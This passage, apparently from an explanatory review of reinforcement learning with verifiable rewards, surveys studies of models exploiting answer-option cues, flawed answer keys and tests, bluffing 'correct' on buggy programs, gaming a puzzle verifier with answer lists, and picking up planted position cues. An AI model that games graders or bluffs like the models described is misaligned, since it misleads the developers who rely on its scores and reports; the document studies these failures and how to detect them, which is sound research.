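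Models might also have reached a slightly wrong result and picked the nearest option. This explains only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. Some of the rest may be grading errors, since a program compared the open answers with the key as numbers or algebraic expressions and could have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

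A model can have a high *E* without surface matching. Solving an equation by trying all four options, for example, exploits the format but still depends on the equation. To separate the two, Raman and colleagues also showed models the options without the question. Every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model at this, and the best scored 13 points above chance. After they subtracted what models could get from the options alone, all but one of the models in that comparison still gained from seeing the options early. Much of the advantage therefore came from using the options together with the question.

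The benchmarks whose options most often revealed the answer were generally written by people as multiple-choice tests from the start. When the wrong options came from a program or from other models' mistakes, models sometimes did worse than chance. This fits the idea that the cues come from the way people write options.

Making the wrong options harder did not reliably fix the problem. MMLU-Pro is a version of the MMLU knowledge test with ten options per question instead of four. Most models were less able to exploit its options, but reasoning models still gained more from them than other models did from MMLU's. Replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct worked better. When models saw only the options, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly because they chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25%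 of the time. In their reasoning traces, they often treated the question as a trick.

Multiple-choice scores matched open-answer performance best when a model reasoned before seeing the options, then had to pick a letter immediately. Most reasoning models can't do this because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in their underlying models and the rest of their training. It does show that a model can earn a reward on a multiple-choice question it couldn't have answered without the options. People seldom supply options when they ask for help. Ouyang and colleagues (2023), whom Raman and colleagues cite, found that requests with options made up 7.2% of the tasks in a collection of shared chatbot conversations.

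### Guessing the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that models which answer without seeing the question often do so without relying on a trivial giveaway. They gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks and told them to use any strategy necessary. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test on which guessing scores about 25%.

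Writing a trace improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw just the answer options, compared with at least 25 when they also saw the question. Longer traces added little.

One of the researchers then sorted 180 ARC traces from three models by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. In one example, the options were lists of cell parts. The model inferred that the question might be about parts found in both plant and animal cells, ruled out the list with chloroplasts and the one with a cell wall, and chose from the remaining lists.

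When a trace guessed the question and reached the right answer, the guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when the answer was wrong. Success depended on guessing the question correctly, since trying to guess it did not in itself make success more likely. Shallow cues were more common in the ARC traces that failed. A model that reconstructs a question from four options and then answers it is using knowledge and inference that the test was supposed to measure, much as a student with partial knowledge would.

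This evidence calls for caution because the benchmarks are public, so a model may have remembered a question instead of inferring it, though none of the guesses reproduced the original wording. A trace also may not describe how the model chose its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks, including one in which GPT-5 used the traces to identify which option the model had picked and was right more than 90% of the time, but they treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

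The study also offers some evidence that models don't rely on these tricks when they don't need to. When models could see the question, they tended to mention shallow cues in their reasoning traces only after solving the problem, as a sanity check. The researchers also trained a small model on multiple-choice questions. Compared with fine-tuning on the answers, reward training improved the model's accuracy with the question more than its accuracy without it.

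An options-only score is an upper limit on how much shallow cues contribute, and the true contribution may be much smaller. But even cleverly reconstructing the question from the options is a problem in reward training, because the model gets the reward without using the question it was given. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle, which is wrong.

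That fixes only one question. A paired test would keep the four original objects but ask which of them keeps food cold. Even a model that chose intelligently would fail this test if it used only the options.

### When the answer key is wrong

Unlike a cue, which lets a model earn the reward without reading, a wrong answer key denies the reward to a model that reads correctly. Suppose the key for the Natalia problem listed 144. Of the five responses in the earlier example, only the one that doubled 48 instead of halving it would earn the reward, and the update would favour that misreading. If no response had reached 144, all five would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The harm therefore depends on whether any response matches the wrong answer, and on how that response reached it.

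Errors are common even in carefully made tests. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. These figures cover errors of every kind, so the share of problems with a wrong answer in the key may be smaller.

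For programming tasks, the software tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a well-known set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because the auditors picked tasks that were difficult for o3, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks are flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

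*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* uses both audits to argue that a model trained on such tasks could earn the reward only by getting around the grader, and might carry the habit over to other tasks. But a model can also earn it by luck, by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key, or by recognising where the task came from. GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and its trace shows that it knew of the setting from the software's release history. The flawed tests rewarded familiarity with the source over a careful reading of the task.

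Nobody outside the companies knows how common such flaws are in training sets. The post suggests that FrontierMath is probably better made than most training tasks, but it also reports that developers now treat resistance to exploits as the most important requirement for a new task.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the 731-task set the company had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete fixes could pass. On a task like that, a model that deals with only the first sentence of the request can earn the same reward as one that does everything asked.

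## How the reward strengthens one strategy over another

A model can earn rewards by following a cue in the training questions or by reading the questions. Training tends to strengthen whichever strategy earns more, but the outcome also depends on how often the model already uses each.

### What the objective measures

The RLVR objective, which Wang and colleagues write in slightly different notation, is the average of the reward *R*:

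*J* = E[*R*], where *R* = 1 if *y* = *k* and 0 otherwise

Here *y* is the model's answer, *k* is the answer in the key, and E is the average over the training questions and the responses the model might give to each. So *J* is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen training question right.

The trace affects *J* only through the answer. For a question *x*, the chance of a correct answer is a sum over all the traces *z* the model might write:

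P(*k* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*k* | *x*, *z*)

Two models that are equally likely to answer each training question correctly have the same *J*, whatever their traces look like. Suppose one model solves the Natalia problem by halving 48 and adding the result to 48, and reaches 72 nine times out of ten. Another has memorized the answer from pretraining and writes it nine times out of ten, after some plausible arithmetic. Both score 0.9, so the objective does not favor either.

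Wang and colleagues propose a different reward, based only on how much the trace raises the probability of the reference answer compared with an empty trace. Arithmetic that has no effect on the answer would then receive no reward. But a trace in which the model picks out a cue and follows it to the right answer would still be rewarded, because it also makes that answer more probable.

### One group of eight responses

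The objective says what training aims for, and the update rule determines how it gets there. Wang and colleagues describe group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the foundational method for RLVR. Within the group of responses to one question, each response gets an advantage, *A*, based on how its reward compares with the others:

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. It is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks as more of them receive the same reward.

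Suppose a model answers a question eight times. It follows a cue four times and reads the question the other four, getting three of those four right. The strategy that the reward strengthens more depends on whether the cue is right.

| | Cue is right | Cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Group mean | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation | 0.331 | 0.484 |
| Advantage of a correct response | +0.38 | +1.29 |
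| Advantage of a wrong response | −2.65 | −0.77 |
| Total for the four cue responses | +1.51 | −3.10 |
| Total for the four reading responses | −1.51 | +3.10 |

When the cue is right, a correct response gets +0.38 whether it came from the cue or from reading. Training favors the cue over reading only because one of the four reading responses contained a slip and got −2.65. If all four had been correct, all eight rewards would have been equal and the group would have had no effect on the model.

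Let *q* be the share of training questions on which the cue is wrong. The gains and losses of the cue responses cancel out when

1.51 × (1 − *q*) = 3.10 × *q*

which gives *q* ≈ 0.33. If fewer than about a third of the questions break the cue, the update strengthens it.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The cue responses then gain 0.5 in total when the cue is right and lose 1.5 when it is wrong, so they break even when the cue fails on exactly 25% of the questions. This figure is more intuitive, because a cue that fails that often is right 75% of the time, as often as reading is.

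The division raises the break-even share because it enlarges advantages most in groups where nearly all the responses are correct or nearly all are wrong. It roughly triples them when seven of eight responses are correct but only doubles them when three are, so the questions on which the cue works get extra weight. The 33% figure assumes that exactly three of the four reading responses are correct every time. If each has a 75% chance of being correct instead, the break-even share is about 29%. Training would then still strengthen the use of a cue that fails on 28% of the questions, even though reading gives the right answer more often.

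### A model with two strategies

In the example, four responses follow the cue and four rely on reading, but this mix changes during training. Let *s* be the share of responses that follow the cue, *c* the cue's accuracy on the training questions, and *a* the accuracy of reading. The average reward is then *sc* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

It is easiest to follow the log-odds of the cue strategy, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are 0 when the model uses both strategies equally and rise as the cue takes over. Raising *s* changes the average reward at the rate *c* − *a*, and raising the log-odds changes *s* at the rate *s*(1 − *s*). An update that follows the slope of the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, therefore gives

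change in log-odds ∝ *s*(1 − *s*)(*c* − *a*)

Which strategy the reward strengthens depends only on which is more accurate on the training questions. If the cue is right 95% of the time, training makes reading less common even if reading is right 90% of the time. On easy questions, reading may be right 99% of the time, and training would then make use of the same cue less common. So training is most likely to strengthen a cue on hard questions, where careful work often ends in a mistake.

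If both strategies are equally accurate, the reward doesn't favor either one. A model that always gets the right answer, sometimes from a cue and sometimes by reading, can keep doing both however long it trains on the same questions. Chance may shift the balance a little, but it mostly stays where pretraining and fine-tuning left it. A model that relies entirely on the cue can also get a perfect training score.

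The strength of the push depends on the factor *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the strategies are equally common but about 0.01 when one makes up 1% of responses, so the push is then 25 times weaker. With eight responses per question, a strategy that rare appears in fewer than 8% of groups, and training on a group in which every response uses the same strategy can't favour one over the other. For the same difference in accuracy, a strategy that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach half of all responses as one that starts at 10%.

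More detailed models have the same feature. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on models that narrow to one strategy during RLVR, derives a formula in which a response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability. The rest of the formula adds up the advantages of all responses, each weighted by how strongly training on it affects the response whose probability is changing. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post about how a model's state before reward training affects the result, uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics".

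Fine-tuning on worked examples can therefore influence which strategy reward training later favors. If the examples make careful reading common from the start, reward training has plenty of it to reinforce. If the model learns to write traces that look careful but still takes its answers from cues, careful reading may remain too rare to become the main strategy.

The two-strategy model is greatly simplified. It assumes the model uses one strategy for all questions, while a real model can follow a cue on one kind of question and read another kind properly. It also assumes that the accuracy of each strategy is fixed. The cue's accuracy stays the same as long as the questions don't change, but reading can improve with practice. A reading strategy that starts out less accurate than the cue can therefore overtake it, provided the model still uses it often enough to get the practice.

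### A race between bluffing and checking

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide direct experimental evidence for such a contest between strategies. They investigated when reward training teaches a model to call a program "correct" even if it has a bug. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but tests can't confirm the answer "correct" because they may miss a bug.

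The reward is *b* for answering "correct", which is not checked, and *r* for giving an input that exposes a bug. A failed attempt to expose one gets nothing. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always gets *b*, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and so gets *pr* on average. Subtracting the group mean keeps this difference, so any group that contains both favours the bluff on average if *b* > *pr*. If *pr* > *b*, it favours the attempt, and honest attempts should persist through training. If a model's attempts succeed 77% of the time, for example, the reward for a successful one has to be at least 1.3 times the reward for the bluff.

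This is the same comparison as between *c* and *a*, but with payoffs instead of accuracies. Bottman and Oblomkov also derive the factor *s*(1 − *s*) for GRPO without the division, so their experiments partly test the two-strategy model.

The researchers trained small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters or fewer, on three kinds of task. One used Python programs, and another used school arithmetic with "I don't know" as the safe answer. The third, used in most of the runs, was logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a certain conclusion follows. To make a puzzle whose conclusion doesn't follow, the researchers changed one item in one rule of a puzzle whose conclusion does, which gave them matched pairs for testing. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" without requiring a valid proof, so that it could serve as the bluff.

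In the puzzle runs that collapsed into bluffing, the model answered "derivable" on at least 97.5% of the derivable puzzles and at least 80% of the underivable ones. Its answer had mostly stopped depending on whether the puzzle was derivable.

The comparison matched the results well. Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. In six of the seven, the researchers also found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed. Many of these results come from only one or two runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

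When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers on underivable puzzles fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs on the easier puzzles, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the model's attempts in these runs rose from 77% to about 86%, which raised the ratio based on the current success rate above 1.

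To test whether improvement was the cause, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but getting better at the puzzles did not increase it. All four control runs collapsed. Across nine matched comparisons below the threshold, five runs with the real checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

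The checker could make up for only a small disadvantage, however. For harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers predicted that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None of the three runs recovered, although they ended with 20% to 47% honest answers, compared with almost none in the control. By the same reasoning, practice should let reading overtake a cue that is slightly more accurate at first, but probably not one that is much more accurate.

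Starting with a more generous reward helped. The researchers first trained a model on the harder puzzles with a reward given only for valid proofs and refutations, then switched to the reward under which the other runs had failed. In all three runs, the model ended with 78% to 82% honest answers. By the time of the switch, its attempts succeeded often enough to earn more reward than bluffing.

### How one question affects the answers to others

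The simple comparison considers only questions on which the bluff is wrong. But "correct" is the right answer for a correct program, and training a model to say so there also makes it more likely to say so about a buggy one. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ, for this spillover, so that a training step makes the model more honest only if the payoff ratio exceeds 1 + κ. (The ratio here uses a success rate that gives more weight to questions on which the model still gives both answers.)

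The spillover is strongest early in training. Once the model reliably recognises correct programs, its responses to them rarely differ, so those groups stop influencing its training. This explains why runs slightly above the threshold became less honest before they improved. On the easier logic puzzles, honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose again to between 94% and 98%. Someone who stopped training at the low point could wrongly conclude that the reward favoured bluffing.

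Training on buggy programs alone removed the dip but caused a worse problem. After ten steps, Bottman and Oblomkov's coding model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct programs. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy too, although it had recognised 80% of them as correct before training.

Raising the payoff for finding bugs had a similar effect. After training at a payoff ratio of 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as they had before training. A designer who notices that a model misses bugs might reasonably raise the reward for finding them, and would end up with a model that reports bugs that don't exist. That model would still score very well on a test that included only buggy programs.

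Reliance on a cue can spread in the same way. If "altogether" reliably means addition in easy problems, training on them may make the model more likely to add in a harder problem where the word is misleading. How much the reliance spreads depends on how similarly the model processes the two kinds of problem, and counting cues in the question set doesn't measure that similarity.

The models that collapsed into bluffing could still tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Before reward training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to separate the two kinds. When they applied the same classifier to ten collapsed models and gave it one puzzle of each kind, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models' answers no longer reflected this information, so by the behavioural definition they had stopped reading, but the finding suggests that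 the right training could restore the skill fairly easily.

Two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from them about reasoning models. The models trained on puzzles and programs wrote their verdict at the beginning of the response, so these runs don't show what happens when a long trace comes first. Training also rewarded false answers, which an accurate answer key never does. With an accurate key, following a cue is rewarded only when the cue gives the right answer, so the cue has to be right on most questions. This difference matters little when training only subtracts the mean reward, because then only average rewards count, but it can matter when training also divides by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would have made honesty easier to sustain on the easier puzzles, whereas in the example with eight responses it favors following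 the cue.

### When there is no shortcut to compete with

In those experiments, the model could always bluff. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a task that allows no comparable bluff, and proved that rewarding only the final answer can then teach a model to work step by step.

The model gets a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains. The links might be 5→3, 4→6, 2→5 and 6→1, with 4 as the starting point. The task is to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Here the answer is 1, because 4 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 1. The model writes one number after another until it writes the end of either chain, and it earns the reward if that end is the correct one. Guessing between the two ends succeeds half the time.

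Ran-Milo and colleagues first show that the model needs intermediate steps. If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can reliably name the right end in a single step once the chains are long enough. With intermediate steps, even a one-layer transformer can do it.

A model can follow the links directly from the starting point to the end, or it can move back and forth along the right chain, mostly in the wrong direction, until it reaches the end. Both methods can earn nearly the full reward because the reward depends only on the last number.

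Their main theorem concerns a simplified one-layer model that begins with a slight preference for stepping forwards. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, training makes almost every step a forward step. The training time needed grows at most with the square of the chain length. The learned method also works from starting points further from the end than any in training, as a general procedure would.

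A companion theorem shows that without easy examples, when every training example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains. One bad jump, for example to the other chain, leaves the final answer with only a 50% chance of being correct. A model with a 10% chance of such a jump at each step avoids one for two steps 81% of the time, but for 50 steps only 0.5% of the time. Nearly every reward on long examples is therefore luck, and a slightly better stepping habit barely increases the reward, whereas on short examples it does so immediately.

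Experiments with ordinary language models point to the same conclusion. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another, rewarding only the answer and its format. When trained on the hardest problems alone, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. When trained on a mix of easy and hard problems, it solved 96.2%. It still solved 91.6% when the mix stopped at two thirds of the full difficulty, so what it learned carried over to harder problems than it had practised. Training on very easy problems alone did not work.

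The researchers also had a language model classify 100 correct solutions to a version in which the relevant variables form a single chain. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain back from the target variable and then calculated forwards. This is good evidence that training on rewarded answers can produce a sound method, and it supports the case for RLVR better than an accuracy score alone would.

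The theorems don't show what happens when a cue earns almost the full reward. The task assigns the numbers at random, so only the links predict which end is right, and a model that ignores them scores 50%. The wandering method is inefficient, but its answer still changes when the links change. The proof therefore shows that training favors one way of reading the links over another, but it doesn't compare reading the links with relying on a cue.

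Suppose someone altered the task so that the correct end was the larger of the two in 95% of the training examples. A model could then ignore the starting point, name the larger end and earn an average reward of 0.95. Early in training, following the links over a long chain earns little more than 0.5. The two-strategy model predicts that training would favor naming the larger end, and that following the links could overtake it only by becoming more than 95% accurate before the model stopped using that strategy.

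Easy examples should help here too, because a model can follow one or two links accurately from early on. But the proof can't show whether they would help enough, because it assumes the data and the starting model treat all numbers alike, and a cue based on which number is larger would violate that assumption. The proof also doesn't cover deeper networks, though the researchers saw the same pattern in experiments that dropped most of their simplifying assumptions.

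### What varied training favours

Mixing many kinds of question might also weaken reliance on cues by making each one useful less often. Suppose a training set has 100 kinds of question, each with a cue that works only there. If the total amount of training stays the same, each cue helps the model get rewards on about 1% of the questions, while reading can help on all 100 kinds. The model could therefore come to rely on reading, even if each cue works better on its own kind of question early in training.

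*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model, applies this idea to a different general strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn the reward and then does that. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed. This relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so making the strategy ten times rarer multiplies the required diversity by a roughly constant factor.

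Checking such a prediction on real training runs requires a way to measure why a strategy spreads. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that Apollo Research published in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is meant to provide one. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on different models and training set-ups.

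Genuine reading is also a general strategy, so if the toy model is right, variety should favor it over a cue tied to one template. Variety would do less to weaken a habit that most question sets reward, such as assuming that the question includes every necessary fact. Adding subjects wouldn't weaken that habit if all the new questions were complete too.

Varying the questions also can't separate reading the question from seeking reward when the answer key is right, because both strategies lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers when the grading criteria differ from the question's requirements, as when software tests cover only part of a requested change.

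## What training experiments show

A shortcut in a finished model may come from reward training or from pretraining. To find out which, researchers can train models and change one thing at a time. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning can produce new ways of passing a verifier without doing the task, and can also amplify ones the model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

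### Rules and lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

The usual verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways. A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." Writing such a list counts as surface matching because the list depends on the labels but ignores the cars. It would stay the same if someone repainted the cars so that a different rule explained the same labels.

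Helff and colleagues detect these lists by checking the model's output a second time, on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. For example, "train0" becomes "t1" and "car0" becomes "c1", while colours and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list fails because it uses names that no longer exist. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the final output, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

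The benchmark has 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels, and each model answered every puzzle once. The table gives each model's number of shortcuts and total response length.

| | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 4.9 |
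| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 6.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 to 3.5 each |

More than nine in ten shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high.

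Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison is confounded because the models differ in many other ways. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which of them had RLVR. The models without RLVR may also not have searched long enough to come across the list, since none of them produced more than 3.5 million tokens, while every model that took a shortcut produced at least 4.9 million. Two Olmo 3 models that definitely had RLVR took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three quarters of all the shortcuts.

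The most informative comparison in the table is between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of RLVR for longer, and it took 13 shortcuts while Olmo 3 took none. This suggests that the longer training caused the shortcuts, but 13 in 1,000 is too few to support a firm conclusion.

Some models phrased their lists as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car1_1", which names one car from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may be pushing models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule.

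### The same model with two verifiers

To test for a cause directly, Helff and colleagues took two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that hadn't been through RLVR and trained both on the train puzzles for about 500 steps with the same settings. One copy received rewards from the usual verifier and the other from a verifier that checked each rule on renamed trains.

With the usual verifier, the model's scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the original-puzzle score kept rising while the other levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 0 to 10. With the renaming verifier, the two scores stayed together throughout.

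Both copies had the same pretraining, size and puzzles, so the gap must come from either the verifier or chance, as there was only one run of each kind. The timing also suggests that reward training turned an occasional behaviour into a habit. The model must have written a list now and then, or there would have been nothing to reward, but for the first 250 steps lists were too rare to separate the scores.

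The experiment also shows that a better verifier can prevent the problem. Renaming takes little work, but it only catches shortcuts that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle happened to have three cars, a rule about three cars would pass both checks, even if the puzzle's author intended a rule about red cars. The method also needs an answer that a program can apply to a changed question. The answer to the Natalia problem is the number 72, which is right only for the original 48 friends. A question writer could ask for a formula instead and have the verifier test it with other numbers.

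All of this evidence comes from one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning, and whether larger models would respond to the two verifiers as the tested models did.

### Planting a cue

The usual verifier for the train puzzles was flawed because it accepted lists. But even a reward that grades every answer correctly can fail to distinguish a model that reads the question from one that follows a cue. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflect common mistakes. In one version of the training set, the right answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. They trained ten models on each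 version and tested them on 135 new questions in which the right answer's position varied.

Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5 1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right after training with varied answer positions. After training with the planted cue, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. In the control runs, the same models trained on the same questions with varied positions and didn't develop the habit, which shows that the training data caused it. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems even with the cue.

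The two-strategy model helps explain the difference, since always choosing A adds little reward for a model that already solves nearly every problem. But Llama 3.1 8B shows that accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Mishra and colleagues also warn that a model's size alone doesn't predict whether it will pick up the cue.

The order of training probably also made the models more likely to learn the cue. In the first stage, they had to answer with a single letter, and they reasoned before answering only in the last stage. Few small models can do several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down, so in the first stage choosing A worked much better than trying to solve the problem.

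Some models could still solve problems they now got wrong. In one test question, juice box B costs 5 dollars more than A, juice box C costs 7 dollars more than A, and the model must say how much more C costs than B. Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3 dollars. To measure this kind of failure, the researchers counted answers in which the last number in the trace was right but the chosen option was wrong. These made up 19% of this model's test answers, compared with none after training with varied positions.

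The habit also spread to questions unlike the ones in training. On 50 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. When asked to choose a career, it picked "earning money by killing people" in 84% of 50 tries when that was option A and never when it was option B. This difference shows that the model was choosing by position rather than from a preference for violence.

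Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with varied answer positions. Qwen2.5 3B recovered on the mathematics questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects in two of its three runs. A developer who checked only the training subject could therefore have thought the problem was gone.

This cue was always right, which is rare in real question sets. Mishra and colleagues point out that weaker cues might have different effects.

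### One task learned, one task guessed

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on two puzzles without planting a cue. They used the same kind of reward for both but got good results on only one. In activity scheduling, the model sees a list of activities with start and end times and has to find the largest set with no overlaps. In the other puzzle, it sees a column of numbers and has to find the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection that rises from top to bottom. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606.

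The model had to give both the selection and its size, but the reward depended only on the size. Each puzzle had exactly one best selection, so the researchers could check whether a model that gave the right size had also found the right items.

Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 responses to each scheduling puzzle in the test set and took the most common answer. Training raised the share of correct schedule sizes from about 24% to 68%, and the share of exactly correct schedules from 0.4% to 34%. The reward did not require the right schedule, and the test puzzles differed in length from the training puzzles, so this is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a method as well as an answer.

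On the increasing subsequence task, the model gave the right length more often but rarely the right numbers. Within a few updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and stated only a length. When the researchers added a small reward for keeping the format, the responses stayed long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model could not run, and the model still chose the numbers poorly.

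To find out what the model was doing instead, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict its answers from simple features of the numbers, such as how many there were and how often one was larger than the one before. The features predicted nothing before training, but explained 74% of the variation in the model's answers afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was using rules of thumb, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Some of the features are quantities that good methods of solving the puzzle also use, and the answers of a model that solved every puzzle perfectly would be predictable too. The mismatch between correct lengths and wrong selections is more convincing evidence.

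Scheduling has a simple solution, which is to keep picking the activity that ends first among those that still fit. The other puzzle requires keeping track of the best selection that ends at each number. Half of the prompts for each puzzle included a hint naming a suitable method, so the model's difficulty was probably in carrying it out. A rough estimate of the length could then earn more reward.

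Rewarding the full selection worked better, raising the share of exactly correct schedules from 34% to about 72% and of exactly correct subsequences from about 8% to about 40%. The model could therefore have learned more about the second puzzle than it did from the reward for size.

Alam and Rastogi tried rewarding the model for correctly sorting the activities by end time, which is the first step of the scheduling method. The model began to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. After 30 updates with this reward, switching back to rewards for the correct size no longer helped.

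### Gains from random rewards

Reward training can create a shortcut, but other experiments suggest that much of what it appears to teach was already in the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 24.1 points with rewards for particular wrong answers.

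Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a behavior the model learned in pretraining. Before the random-reward training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code, and those responses were correct more often than the others. After the training, more than 90% of responses contained code. The researchers got much of the same benefit without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points.

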